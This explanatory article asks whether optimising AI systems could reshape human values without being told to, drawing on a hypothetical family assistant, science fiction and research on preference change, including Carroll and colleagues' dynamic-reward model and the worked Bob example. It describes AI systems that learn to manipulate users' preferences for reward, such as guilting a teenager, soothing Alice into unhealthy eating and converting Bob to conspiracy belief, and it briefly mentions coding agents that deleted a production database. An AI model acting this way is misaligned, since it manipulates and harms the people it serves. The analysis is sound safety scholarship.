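# Whether powerful AI could reshape human values and traits it was not directed to change

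## What does it mean for an AI to change people without being told to?

An AI system that pursues a goal can change what the people around it want, how they treat each other and what they find funny. Sometimes a person has asked for the change. The harder case is a change that nobody asked for, which happens while the system is doing some other task. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, have studied this problem under several names, including manipulation, preference change and value change. It overlaps with older questions in psychology, such as how stable a personality is, and in philosophy, such as which of a person's successive selves should decide for the others. People in these fields use the same words in different senses, so this section starts by defining them.

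### One household and five words

In a hypothetical family, two parents, their fifteen-year-old daughter and their six-year-old son tease one another over dinner most evenings. They install an assistant that can talk, play music, manage the calendar and pick up sound in the kitchen, and tell it to keep their evenings free of conflict.

Teasing looks a lot like what the assistant is there to prevent. Eckert, Winkler and Cartmill (2020), in *Just kidding*, place it on the border between aggression and play. For a tease to work, the teaser has to guess how the other person will take it, and the other person has to see the friendly intention behind mildly abrasive behaviour. A successful tease may bring them closer, but one that fails can turn into bullying. *Playing with Expectations*, an article on how humour develops in children, records a girl of six and a half who told her parents at the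 table that they were old and her father was the oldest in the house, then said she was kidding and hugged them. A program designed to detect insults would probably have flagged her remark as one.

An *optimiser* is a system that selects actions by how well they score on an *objective*, the measure that people train or tell it to increase. The family's instruction has to become such a measure. Suppose it is the number of evenings per month without a raised voice, a slammed door or a complaint to the assistant. Like any such number, it omits much that the family cares about.

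*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses "optimiser" more strictly, for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it holds water in very well, but the person who designed it was. The assistant may meet the definition by comparing plans for the evening and picking the one with the best predicted result, or it may only have habits that training kept because they scored well. The looser sense covers both cases, and the family would have trouble telling them apart.

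A *preference* is what a person would choose or rate higher at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its basic form as a comparison, in which someone prefers X to Y. The son, for instance, would rather have his sister mock his drawing than ignore it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that economists often infer preferences from choices, while philosophers and some social scientists simply ask, and that both methods go wrong. People choose with limited time and knowledge, and their answers can be dishonest or can depend on how the question is phrased. The paper also stresses *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as the daughter may have if she enjoys a cruel joke but wishes she didn't.

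A *value* is a standard by which a person judges choices, including their own preferences, and it lasts longer and applies more widely than a preference. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* summarises the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account, which treats values as abstract goals that apply across situations. If a father thinks that people should be able to laugh at themselves, he will expect it of his boss as well as his son. A *trait* is a lasting disposition, such as a sense of humour, curiosity or a way of speaking. Values and traits can share their content. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* gives the example of kindness, which can be part of someone's character or something they consider important. It also notes that some researchers take values to be little more than the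 surface of traits. The distinction is still worth keeping because a family could lose its sense of humour and still think that humour matters.

### Four ways for the teasing to stop

Three years later nobody at that table teases anybody. Four different histories could lie behind it.

Somebody may have ordered the AI to change people. A parent who is fed up with sarcasm might tell the assistant to discourage it, or a manufacturer that wants homes to be polite might build this in. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets such cases aside on the grounds that other researchers have already studied deliberate manipulation with algorithms extensively. It focuses on systems that learn to manipulate although no designer intended it. In the three remaining histories, nobody gave such an order.

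The change may instead have raised the assistant's score. Suppose a joke goes wrong about once a fortnight and ends in a slammed door. During training, the assistant tries telling the daughter afterwards that her father looked hurt. She jokes less for the next few weeks, fewer doors slam, and training strengthens the assistant's habit of telling her. A family with no taste for teasing is easier to keep quiet, so the loss of that taste helps raise the score. The assistant has an *influence incentive*, which means that changing a person raises its score, whether or not anyone intended that. Carroll and colleagues give a similar informal definition, in which an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. They caution that a system may have an incentive and never act on it, because it had too little data or never hit upon the behaviour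 during training.

A third possibility is that the assistant never acts on anyone's sense of humour. Most quarrels start in the half hour after dinner, so it fills that time with a podcast for the father, a maths game for the son and a call to a friend for the daughter. Quarrels drop the same evening. But the family also used to tease each other in that half hour, and after three years without practice they have lost the knack. This change is a by-product that the assistant's objective neither rewards nor penalises.

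A rough way to tell a rewarded change from a by-product is to imagine that the assistant does exactly the same things but the family's taste for teasing stays fixed. If the assistant's score would fall, the change was part of how it earned that score, and if the score would stay the same, the change was a by-product.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a training method that gives an agent no incentive to control a person's preferences. They note that the agent may still affect those preferences systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. Whether that is safe depends on whether the preferences are *stable*, by which they mean that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do damage. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used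 as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable. A family's way of joking seems less so, since it depends on practice and on everyone knowing what the others will take badly.

Finally, the assistant may have done nothing to affect teasing, and the family adapted to living in a world with AI. They know about the microphone, and a joke about Grandma feels different when there is a recording of it somewhere. The children spend their afternoons with chatbots that never tease, and people who tease start to seem a bit much to them. Teasing has also faded in their friends' homes.

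At first this may be no more than caution. In *1. Premise one*, an essay on whether human values can change, Ammann (2023) does not count it as a change in values when someone acts under pressure against values they still hold, such as a person at gunpoint. By that test, a family that goes quiet in the kitchen but still teases each other in the car has not changed its values. But Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour often comes before a new preference and gives rise to it, and that people on average prefer activities that are easier for them. The family may therefore come to like quiet dinners after having enough of them.

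It is hard to know whom to blame for a change like that. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accident leaves out harms that arise because a technology changes the setting in which people act. Their example is European railways before the First World War. On one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so contributed to the outbreak of war, even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural, and changing one actor's behaviour often does little to reduce them. For example, the neighbours would still find teasing odd even if the family got rid of the assistant.

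A real household would probably show some mixture of these, and the family couldn't tell in what proportions. The proportions would matter for any fix, because a better-designed score might stop the assistant's talks with the daughter without changing the after-dinner podcasts.

### From the vase to the person who owns it

Machine learning researchers have a standard account of by-products. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call the harmful ones "negative side effects" and give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because it gains from taking the straight path and breaking the vase doesn't affect its reward.

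Amodei and colleagues argue that a designer who specifies one task and ignores the rest of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, including things that it would be harmful to change. The objective then doesn't penalize disruption, so the system may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the system could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and listing everything may not be feasible. They expect such effects to be bad on average, because the environment may already reflect people's preferences and a disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better.

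"Side effect" is a broader term than "negative side effect". It covers any change, good or bad, that a system causes but that its objective neither requires nor forbids.

Much of this applies to the dinner table. The family built up its jokes over years, the jokes suit the people who make them, and no designer would think to list them. But the 2016 paper's examples of side effects all concern the surroundings. Amodei and colleagues mention the manipulation of human behaviour only briefly, under a separate problem they call reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. More recent accidents can also resemble the vase example. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) mentions coding agents that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on.

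When a side effect of an AI's actions is a change in people, they may like it only as a result of that change. Amodei and colleagues remark that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it, but this reasoning fails in such cases. It is sensible for objects such as a vase, because breaking the vase doesn't affect its owner's judgement, and the owner can still object.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. But training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. So it soothes her and ends up supporting a routine of unhealthy eating. By the end, Alice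 is truly satisfied and endorses the influence, though she would have found it horrifying at the start.

The final Alice is sincere and may be right, but her satisfaction is poor evidence. She would be equally satisfied whether the assistant had helped her to a wiser view of food or worn down a resolution she was right to make. A glowing review from the family in year three has the same weakness. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that when a system estimates a person's well-being from behaviour and feedback, its own actions can shape that person's later preferences and beliefs, and that optimisation without further limits ignores this.

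None of this shows that the earlier person should be the judge. Carroll and colleagues give a second example, Bob, who wants his assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them. If he did come to believe in them, he would want the assistant always to show them, even if he later stopped believing. Nothing the assistant could do is best by both standards. One can also change the story so that the influence looks welcome while keeping the mathematics of the example the same, which suggests that the pattern of preferences alone does not determine whose judgment should count. Cardiff University's *choosing for changing selves i* describes the same puzzle without AI, in which a person who expects parenthood to change their values must decide beforehand which set of values to choose by.

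The same problem arises with the family. The son may have hated every one of those dinners. He was six, and Eckert and colleagues cite studies in which younger children recognised only the negative sides of teasing. If so, the quiet is an improvement that the earlier family, led by its loudest members, would have rejected. If neither the earlier nor the later verdict can settle the matter, the answer has to depend partly on how the change came about. *The Value Change Problem*, the series that includes Ammann's essay, accordingly requires that AI systems neither cause changes in values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate ones.

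### Whose values are drifting

"Value drift" has two meanings in this literature. Human value drift is gradual, unchosen change in the values of a person or a society. The term can also refer to change in an AI system's own values, or whatever serves as values in a machine. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) study a question of the second kind in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, examining what else changes in a language model when developers train a particular value into it.

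A change in an AI and a change in the people who use it can each happen without the other. A household assistant's objective could stay the same for three years while the family using it changes greatly. A software update could also make the assistant more flattering, and the family could ignore the flattery and stay the same. The two changes can also be connected. Arora and colleagues are partly concerned that a value trained into a model may make its language more addictive or sycophantic, which could harm the person using it.

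An assistant's record of what a user values can differ from what the user values now. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) separates the two in a model of simulated users, each with a personal assistant. Neighbours pull a user's values towards the local average, while the assistant pulls them towards its record of that user. If the record updates slowly, the assistant pulls the user towards what they used to value. Suppose the daughter had a bad month at fifteen and told the assistant that she couldn't stand jokes about herself. By eighteen she has got over it, but the assistant still steers conversation away from anything that might sting, so she has fewer and fewer chances to find out that she no longer minds. If this continues until her values stop changing, the result is *lock-in*, in which a system keeps values fixed by reinforcing the present ones.

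## What have stories said about machines that change human nature?

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Jokester" (*Infinity Science Fiction*, December 1956), the human race loses its sense of humour because a computer answers a question. The computer is Multivac, a giant machine that appears in more than a dozen of Asimov's stories. Only a handful of recognised geniuses, the Grand Masters, can tell which questions are worth asking it. One of them, Noel Meyerhof, has started telling it jokes, and the senior computer analyst begins to worry about Meyerhof's state of mind.

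Meyerhof has noticed that everyone who tells a joke got it from somebody else or from a book, and that nobody claims to have made one up, except for puns, which people groan at. So he asks Multivac where jokes come from. Multivac answers that extraterrestrials use humour to study human psychology, much as humans study mice. The aliens made people react differently to puns so that they could tell responses to their own jokes from responses to human ones. Meyerhof then asks what will happen when humanity learns this. Multivac replies that humour will be useless as a research tool and the aliens will stop using it. The characters find that they can't recall a single joke.

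In this story, the aliens remove humour, not Multivac. Multivac only answers questions, and it gains nothing from people losing the ability to laugh. The aliens remove the trait because their subjects have found out about the study, as a psychologist might drop an experiment once the volunteers had guessed its purpose.

It also predicts the loss correctly, but only because Meyerhof asks about it, after he has already asked his first question. Nobody thought a question about jokes might be dangerous, and the one person who was worried was worried about Meyerhof's sanity. Asimov Reviews, a website on his fiction, suggests reading the story as a satire on science as a religion, with the Grand Masters as priests whose actions nobody may question. On that reading, the people deserve a good share of the blame.

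"Jokester" supports a fairly narrow claim, that a machine can end a human trait by revealing the truth, if the trait depends on people not knowing it. The story doesn't address whether an optimiser would gradually erode humour, or whether people would stop missing it. Asimov's characters notice the loss at once, while the family at the dinner table could lose its teasing over three years and be content. Asimov also assumes that outsiders supplied our jokes, so humour was never really ours. A trait that people keep going among themselves would presumably be harder to eliminate.

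### Safety at the cost of daring

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), machines alter human minds. Underhill is selling simple household robots in a small town when a competitor opens a shop there. The competitor's "humanoids" offer their services free and follow a single directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They soon replace the police officers and bank tellers, and Underhill goes out of business. They forbid anything that might hurt anyone, and they watch everybody closely enough to enforce this. When people resist, the humanoids take them away and operate on their brains so that they can live happily under supervision.

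Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids after his earlier discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet. The two men try to disable the humanoids and fail. Sledge comes back from surgery with no memory of his past and tells Underhill that he is happy. At the end of the story, Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

Nobody ordered the humanoids to perform the surgery. They had an influence incentive to do it, because Sledge had written a directive about harm, and a man who no longer wants to fight his guardians is easier to guard. Underhill's resignation doesn't serve the directive in this way. The humanoids wouldn't let him do anything risky, so they could protect him just as well if he still longed to work. He gives up because the world around him has no use for his efforts.

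Williamson said in a 1991 interview that he had set out to show a perfect machine proving perfectly destructive. He realized only much later that the story's emotional force came from his own experience of smothering care. He had spent his first years on an isolated ranch in the Sierra Madre, where his mother was terrified of the surroundings and kept him in a crib for too long. He felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

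In Stanisław Lem's novel *Return from the Stars* (1961), a procedure rather than a machine changes human nature. Hal Bregg, an astronaut, comes home after ten years of his own time and 127 years of Earth's to find that society has made the procedure, called betrization, compulsory for all children. It neutralises aggressive impulses, and wars and violence have disappeared. Its side effect is an extreme aversion to risk, and people have come to regard space travel as youthful adventurism. Bregg concludes that "they have killed the man in man".

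In this case, people deliberately changed human nature to end violence, but the treatment they used also suppressed daring, which they had not intended. An AI system told to reduce aggression could likewise reduce daring if the two traits have a common cause.

Betrization removed everyone else's daring before they could miss it. Bregg never has the treatment, although people press him to accept a substitute, but ordinary life among betrizated people has much the same effect on him. He marries a local woman, Eri, and gradually comes to see things her way. When members of his old crew plan another expedition, he is content to let them go.

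This is less clearly a loss than his complaint suggests. In its description of a 2020 edition, Penguin says that the astronauts are no heroes and that Bregg, faced with people who can't fight back, "behaves abominably". The literary scholar Peter Swirski titled an essay on the novel "Betrization Is the Worst Solution... With the Exception of All Others". Lem himself, in a comment on his official site, Lem.pl, calls betrization an interesting concept but says he slightly oversimplified its realisation. Kucharczyk (2022) reports in *The Body and the Universe* that the critic Andrzej Stoff takes the book to be mainly about one man lost in a strange world. Stoff finds it more of a story and less of an essay than other works by Lem.

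### The earring and its defenders

"The Whispering Earring" is a short story that Scott Alexander (2012) published on his blog under the heading *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. The earring gives its wearer advice that always begins "Better for you if you...". The advice is meant to make the wearer as happy as possible, and it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. At first it covers only major decisions, but later it extends to bedtimes and breakfasts. Finally the earring switches to a language of hisses and clicks that correspond to single muscle movements, and with practice the wearer's body responds to these by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large and happy families. Priests who prepare the wearers' bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away.

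The earring's wearers lose their judgement through disuse, as a side effect of obeying it. Obedience serves the earring's aim, since good advice only helps people who take it, but the advice would be just as good for a wearer who could still decide unaided.

The earring first tells every wearer, "Better for you if you take me off," and never repeats the suggestion. A sage named Kadmi Rachumion confirms this from the records, questions the earring for two hours, then takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

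Some readers would have kept the earring on. One of the first to comment on Alexander's post asked who cares *who* is living such a successful life, so long as somebody is. Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived roughly her life, only better. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* (2026), the fullest defence, argues that the story is much friendlier to the earring than people remember. The earring pursues no goal foreign to the wearer, and the histories of 274 wearers contain nobody who regretted following its advice. No gentle person in the story becomes a monster. If the neocortex is gone and a coherent person still loves their family, the essay argues, then the memories and preferences must now be running in the earring. That would make it something like a mind upload, and a reader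 who thinks a person is a pattern of thought rather than a particular piece of tissue needn't see a death in it. The earring's first warning then looks like informed consent, offered to people who might disagree.

The earring's clean record is weaker than it looks. Alexander writes that no recorded wearer ever disobeyed the earring without regretting it. But everyone who kept it on had disobeyed its first advice, which was to take it off. Taken literally, the record means they all regretted wearing it, however well they lived. If that first refusal doesn't count, the records leave out the decision that matters most. According to the essay, "no recorded regret" could also mean that wearers had lost the ability to express any.

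When the author posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI, one commenter objected that a faithful upload would make the decisions the wearer would have made, whereas the earring makes better ones. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a chess program's moves, the commenter wrote, he would win more games and play less chess. The author answered that Ritalin also improves his decisions, and that he doesn't value the struggle for its own sake. His essay supports the comparison with medication by noting that he endorses the drug's effects even when he is off it. An earring wearer loses that check after enough years, because not much of the person is left to take the earring off and think it over.

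Others doubt that the wearer's personality would survive. In the discussion under Dentosal's *Sadly the whispering earring* (2026), a commenter argued that the earring would keep acting like its wearer only as long as that made the wearer happiest. Many mannerisms aren't needed for happiness, and someone whose muscles obey the earring directly might not notice losing them. The same commenter conceded that Alexander never mentions whether personalities change, so both views go beyond what he wrote.

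Dentosal's post applies the story to their own life. After a couple of months of using Anthropic's AI model Claude as a diary, Dentosal was finishing tasks that had waited for years. Whenever Dentosal confessed to falling short, Claude offered reassurance or suggested a smaller step, and Dentosal had begun to believe the reassurance. Dentosal expects their perfectionism to fade and to be happy about it, but finds the prospect sad now. This is one person's report, and Dentosal suspects that some of the new energy came from the arrival of spring. Even the earring's 2026 defender agrees that present models fall well short of it, since nobody knows whether they would preserve the values of a user who delegated deeply to them.

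Alexander may have meant something else. Readers quote him as later saying that the parable hadn't worked, and that he had meant it to be about the danger of becoming too powerful oneself.

### A system that grants whatever people picture

The newest of the five stories is "Positive Feedback Only", which appeared on LessWrong in 2026. Its human author brainstormed with Claude and chose what to keep, Claude wrote the text, and the author made the final edits. In the story, another species has built a superintelligence to make reality match what thinking beings want it to be. The system infers their wishes from what they imagine. This works for its makers because they don't imagine unwanted things in detail, except as a step towards something better. The system then encounters humans, who constantly imagine in detail things they don't want.

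In one story, a system takes whatever people picture as a wish and grants it. A researcher spends an afternoon imagining that her grant application will fail, down to the wording of the email, and it fails. A driver has an unwanted thought of swerving into the oncoming lane, and the car behind him swerves into it. A study of the effect makes a tabletop wargame's mythology more popular, and the game's four hostile gods soon become real. People can't explain the mistake to the system because they would have to picture it, and the system would take that as another wish.

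People in the story learn to picture less. They avoid vivid images even when they want them, and they make films with happy endings and sweet music. The bad events become rarer, but nobody in the story knows whether the system has adjusted or just has less material to work with. The system never acts on anyone's imagination; people dull their own to protect themselves. At the end they still want vivid images, so they have so far lost a habit. Values would have changed if their children grew up finding such images distasteful.

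The table sorts the changes into those somebody ordered, those that helped the agent towards its aim, those that were incidental, and those that came from people adapting to a new situation.

| Story | What the agent aimed at | What changed in people | How the change came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jokester" (1956) | Multivac: to answer questions. The aliens: to study people | The sense of humour disappears | Incidental for Multivac, deliberate for the aliens |
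| "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) | To guard people from harm | Resisters lose the will to resist, and others give up on work | Surgery helps the aim; idleness is an adaptation |
| *Return from the Stars* (1961) | A society without violence | Aggression goes, and daring with it | Loss of aggression ordered, loss of daring incidental; Bregg adapts |
| "The Whispering Earring" (2012) | The wearer's happiness | The wearer's own judgement withers | Incidental |
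| "Positive Feedback Only" (2026) | To make reality match what minds picture | Imagination becomes bland | Adaptation |

Only Williamson's machines set out to alter anybody's mind, and they do it in order to keep people safe.

### What a story is evidence of

Every one of these stories describes a loss, but they are very weak evidence of how often such losses will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, explained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that storytelling and forecasting have different needs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. That may be far more likely than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. For the same reason, writers tend to invent sinister earrings rather than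 helpful ones. When Williamson turned his story into a novel, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, asked for a new ending that relied on psychic powers, presumably with his readers in mind rather than because he had new information about robots.

Yudkowsky also complains that stories don't come with probabilities. He parodies the idea with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A novelist has to pick one, and then make hundreds of further choices, each of which makes the whole story less likely. For "Jokester" to be true, aliens must be studying us, they must be using jokes to do it, the study must fail once we know about it, the aliens must then withdraw humour entirely, and the withdrawal must take effect at once. If each of those five had an even chance given the ones before, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Even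 that is much too high, because the chance that aliens are studying us is far below even.

A story can also distort thinking before anyone estimates a probability. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to single out a scenario in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one scenario among 2^100 takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, four candidates remain, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the scenarios worth discussing. Someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has picked a scenario without that evidence. Someone who first thinks about the loss of humour through "Jokester" might likewise watch for a sudden, obvious disappearance and never consider a less obvious cause, such as an assistant that fills the half hour after dinner.

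Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion about brain-computer interfaces, somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had such technology and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a man who had never existed. He thinks the worst damage is that other authors' imaginations stop people from using their own.

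Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, replies that fiction can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. He says a main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given some weight from the start. Such hypotheses are useful because people, unlike a perfect reasoner, don't have time to consider every possibility. Someone who reads Lem might ask for the first time what else a treatment for aggression would remove, which is a good question even if betrization is impossible. One commenter objected that in a sane world such ideas would come from serious analysis of the future, and another said that *1984* had left them too paranoid.

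Readers can also learn about themselves from stories. *Learning from counterfactuals*, a later LessWrong post, argues that people learn from their reactions to events that never happened, because the same brain experiences both real and imagined events. A reader who is disturbed by Sledge's happiness after surgery probably wants more from life than to feel happy. That reaction is evidence about the reader's values even if nobody ever builds a humanoid.

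But authors can choose details that push readers toward a reaction. Brain surgery and a wasted neocortex would put most people off, whatever they think about taking advice. A reader of Alexander's post with the username ari_rahikkala complained that the brain damage made the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed a pair of glasses instead. The glasses make salad taste amazing and make people pitching bad career moves sound annoying. The wearer chooses how strong the effect is by turning a knob from 0, which is ordinary perception, to 1. The glasses change what the wearer likes, whereas the earring mostly takes over the wearer's decisions. The wearer would still feel in charge at every step, and ari_rahikkala worried that the only way to find out whether to wear the glasses might be to put them on and look in a mirror.

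## Why might an optimising system change what people want?

Somebody would have to design ari_rahikkala's glasses to change what their wearer likes, but the family's assistant could come to discourage teasing without anyone planning it, because a family that doesn't tease is easier to keep quiet. The same influence incentive can arise in any system scored on how satisfied people are, since some wants are easier to satisfy than others.

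The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a social media feed can get more clicks by changing its users. A feed that earns money from clicks does well if it can predict what each user will click on. It can predict better by learning more about the user or by making the user more predictable, and clicks alone give it no reason to prefer learning. This argument is about what the objective rewards and doesn't establish how much any feed has changed its users.

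The argument applies to a real feed only if some users are easier to please or predict than others, the feed can make people more like those users, and its training gives it credit for the clicks that follow. It seems likely enough that some users are easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that more content may exist for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. It is harder to establish whether feeds can change people and whether training rewards them for it.

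### A model of a person who changes

Carroll, Russell and colleagues state the argument mathematically in the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and Bob. They build on the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent making a series of decisions. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and the agent receives a reward. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over its *horizon*, the number of future steps it takes into account. In the standard model, the rule that assigns rewards never changes. This works for chess, where the goal is always to win, but people change their minds about what they want.

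A *dynamic reward* Markov decision process lets the rule change along with the person. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of possible *cognitive states* of the person. A single cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how the person would rate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
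- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world and the person end up in a given pair of new states after the system takes action aₜ at step t. The new θ depends on the action, so the system can change the person.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, as rated by someone in cognitive state θ.

The same action can now get two different ratings, and the designer has to decide whose rating to count. If every step gets the rating of the person as they are at that step, the system maximises *real-time reward*:

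Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), for t from 0 to H − 1,

where H is the horizon. If every step gets the rating of the person as they were at the start, it maximises *initial reward*:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), for t from 0 to H − 1.

The formulas differ only in the subscript on θ. The 2024 paper compares eight such objectives. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise long-term engagement come close to optimising real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

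A change in θ can be much smaller than a change in values. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast will rate a second breakfast lower. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count hunger as a change in what a person wants, but they note that current methods of learning preferences from behaviour don't separate the two. Under the model, a system also influences somebody if it changes their mind with good evidence, so an incentive to influence people in this sense isn't necessarily sinister.

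### Ten steps with Bob

Bob's case has two actions and two cognitive states, and the outside world stays the same. Showing Bob conspiracy theories makes him a believer, while doing nothing lets him return to his original scepticism. The sceptical Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. The believing Bob rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. The same four ratings apply to another of the paper's examples, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her in peace, and she wants nudges only after she has had one.

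Suppose the system maximises real-time reward and shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step. He is a sceptic at the first exposure, which scores −100. By the second he is a believer, so every exposure from then on scores +100. The total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1). If the system always does nothing, Bob remains a sceptic and the total is 10H.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
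|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Over two steps, the believer's approval cancels out the sceptic's objection, and the system scores higher by leaving Bob alone. From three steps on, influencing him scores higher, and the lead grows by 90 points with each extra step. Mixing the two doesn't help. If the system converts Bob and then stops, the believer rates the silence at −100. If it waits a step before converting him, it scores 710 over ten steps instead of 800. A table in the paper's appendix lists this as a case in which influence is the better choice at every horizon, but the main text matches the totals here.

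The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Let c be the size of the initial penalty, g the reward per step after the change, and d the reward per step for doing nothing. Influence wins when

−c + g(H − 1) > dH, or, if g is larger than d, when H > (c + g) / (g − d).

For Bob this is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. If he objected a hundred times as strongly at first, with a rating of −10,000, influence would still produce more total reward at 113 steps, which is less than four months at one step a day. A strong initial objection therefore only delays the point at which influence produces more reward. The incentive disappears if the believer is no more rewarding than the sceptic was when left alone, because the system then never makes up the reward it lost at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed.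 If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the change is always worthwhile for the system over a long enough horizon.

One might object that Bob's rating of −100 must be wrong, because if he truly dreaded becoming a believer, his rating should be low enough to outweigh all the later approval, however long it lasts. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets the sceptic choose his rating strategically to outvote the believer. The believer could then raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

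A system that maximises real-time reward would convert Bob whether or not doing so is right. One could argue that it is right, since he will be pleased at nine steps out of ten. But this assumes that a point from the sceptic is worth as much as a point from the believer, and that a person's good is a sum over separate moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence a person if every best plan makes the person's cognitive states develop differently from how they would have if the system had always done nothing. This definition is wider than the one used so far because it includes by-products. The family's loss of teasing would count if every top-scoring plan included the after-dinner podcasts, even though the assistant gains nothing from that loss.

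### Judging everything by the person at the start

Initial reward seems to solve Bob's problem. Ten steps of conspiracy theories now score −1,000, because the sceptic rates every step, while doing nothing still scores 100. The believer's approval no longer adds to the score, so the system leaves Bob alone.

Scoring outcomes by the preferences the system first learned works less well if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories at that point. The system then scores highest by showing him conspiracy theories at every step. If he stopped believing them, the system would show him more and turn him back into a believer, because it would still use the ratings he gave as one. Updating the record of his preferences may not end this lock-in, because by the time anyone asks Bob again, the system has kept him a believer and he will probably ask for more of the same.

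A developer could end up with this objective by taking steps that seem sensible. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie. The developer first learns what Charlie rates highly, then trains the chatbot to score well by those ratings over long simulated conversations. If Charlie initially approves of some unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

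A system that maximises initial reward can also stop someone acquiring a taste. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. At first they like only carrying plates. If they wander across the kitchen, they could easily bring back an onion and help the team's score, but doing so would make them like onions a little and spend less time on plates. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore has an incentive to block their way to the onions. If the robot maximises real-time reward instead, it has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions, because each soup gives someone who enjoys carrying onions more trips to enjoy.

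A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences may still have reason to change them. In the paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, and by his new preferences every further step scores −10. The assistant keeps urging him on because it still scores outcomes by his original preferences. It could satisfy those only by making him a poet, which made him stop wanting to be one.

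### How far ahead the system looks

Since Bob was safe over two steps, shortening the horizon is an obvious fix. Some influence takes many steps, and a system can't carry out a five-step plan in training if it only ever works over three. Other influence is possible within a short horizon but brings too little reward before the horizon ends, as with Bob. However, a system that can't plan ahead is usually less useful.

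A system that optimises over a short horizon can miss the harm its influence does later. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the feed less afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead will count the clicks lost later and may stop using it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile for the system to build up a compulsive habit in the user, which a one-step system could not plan.

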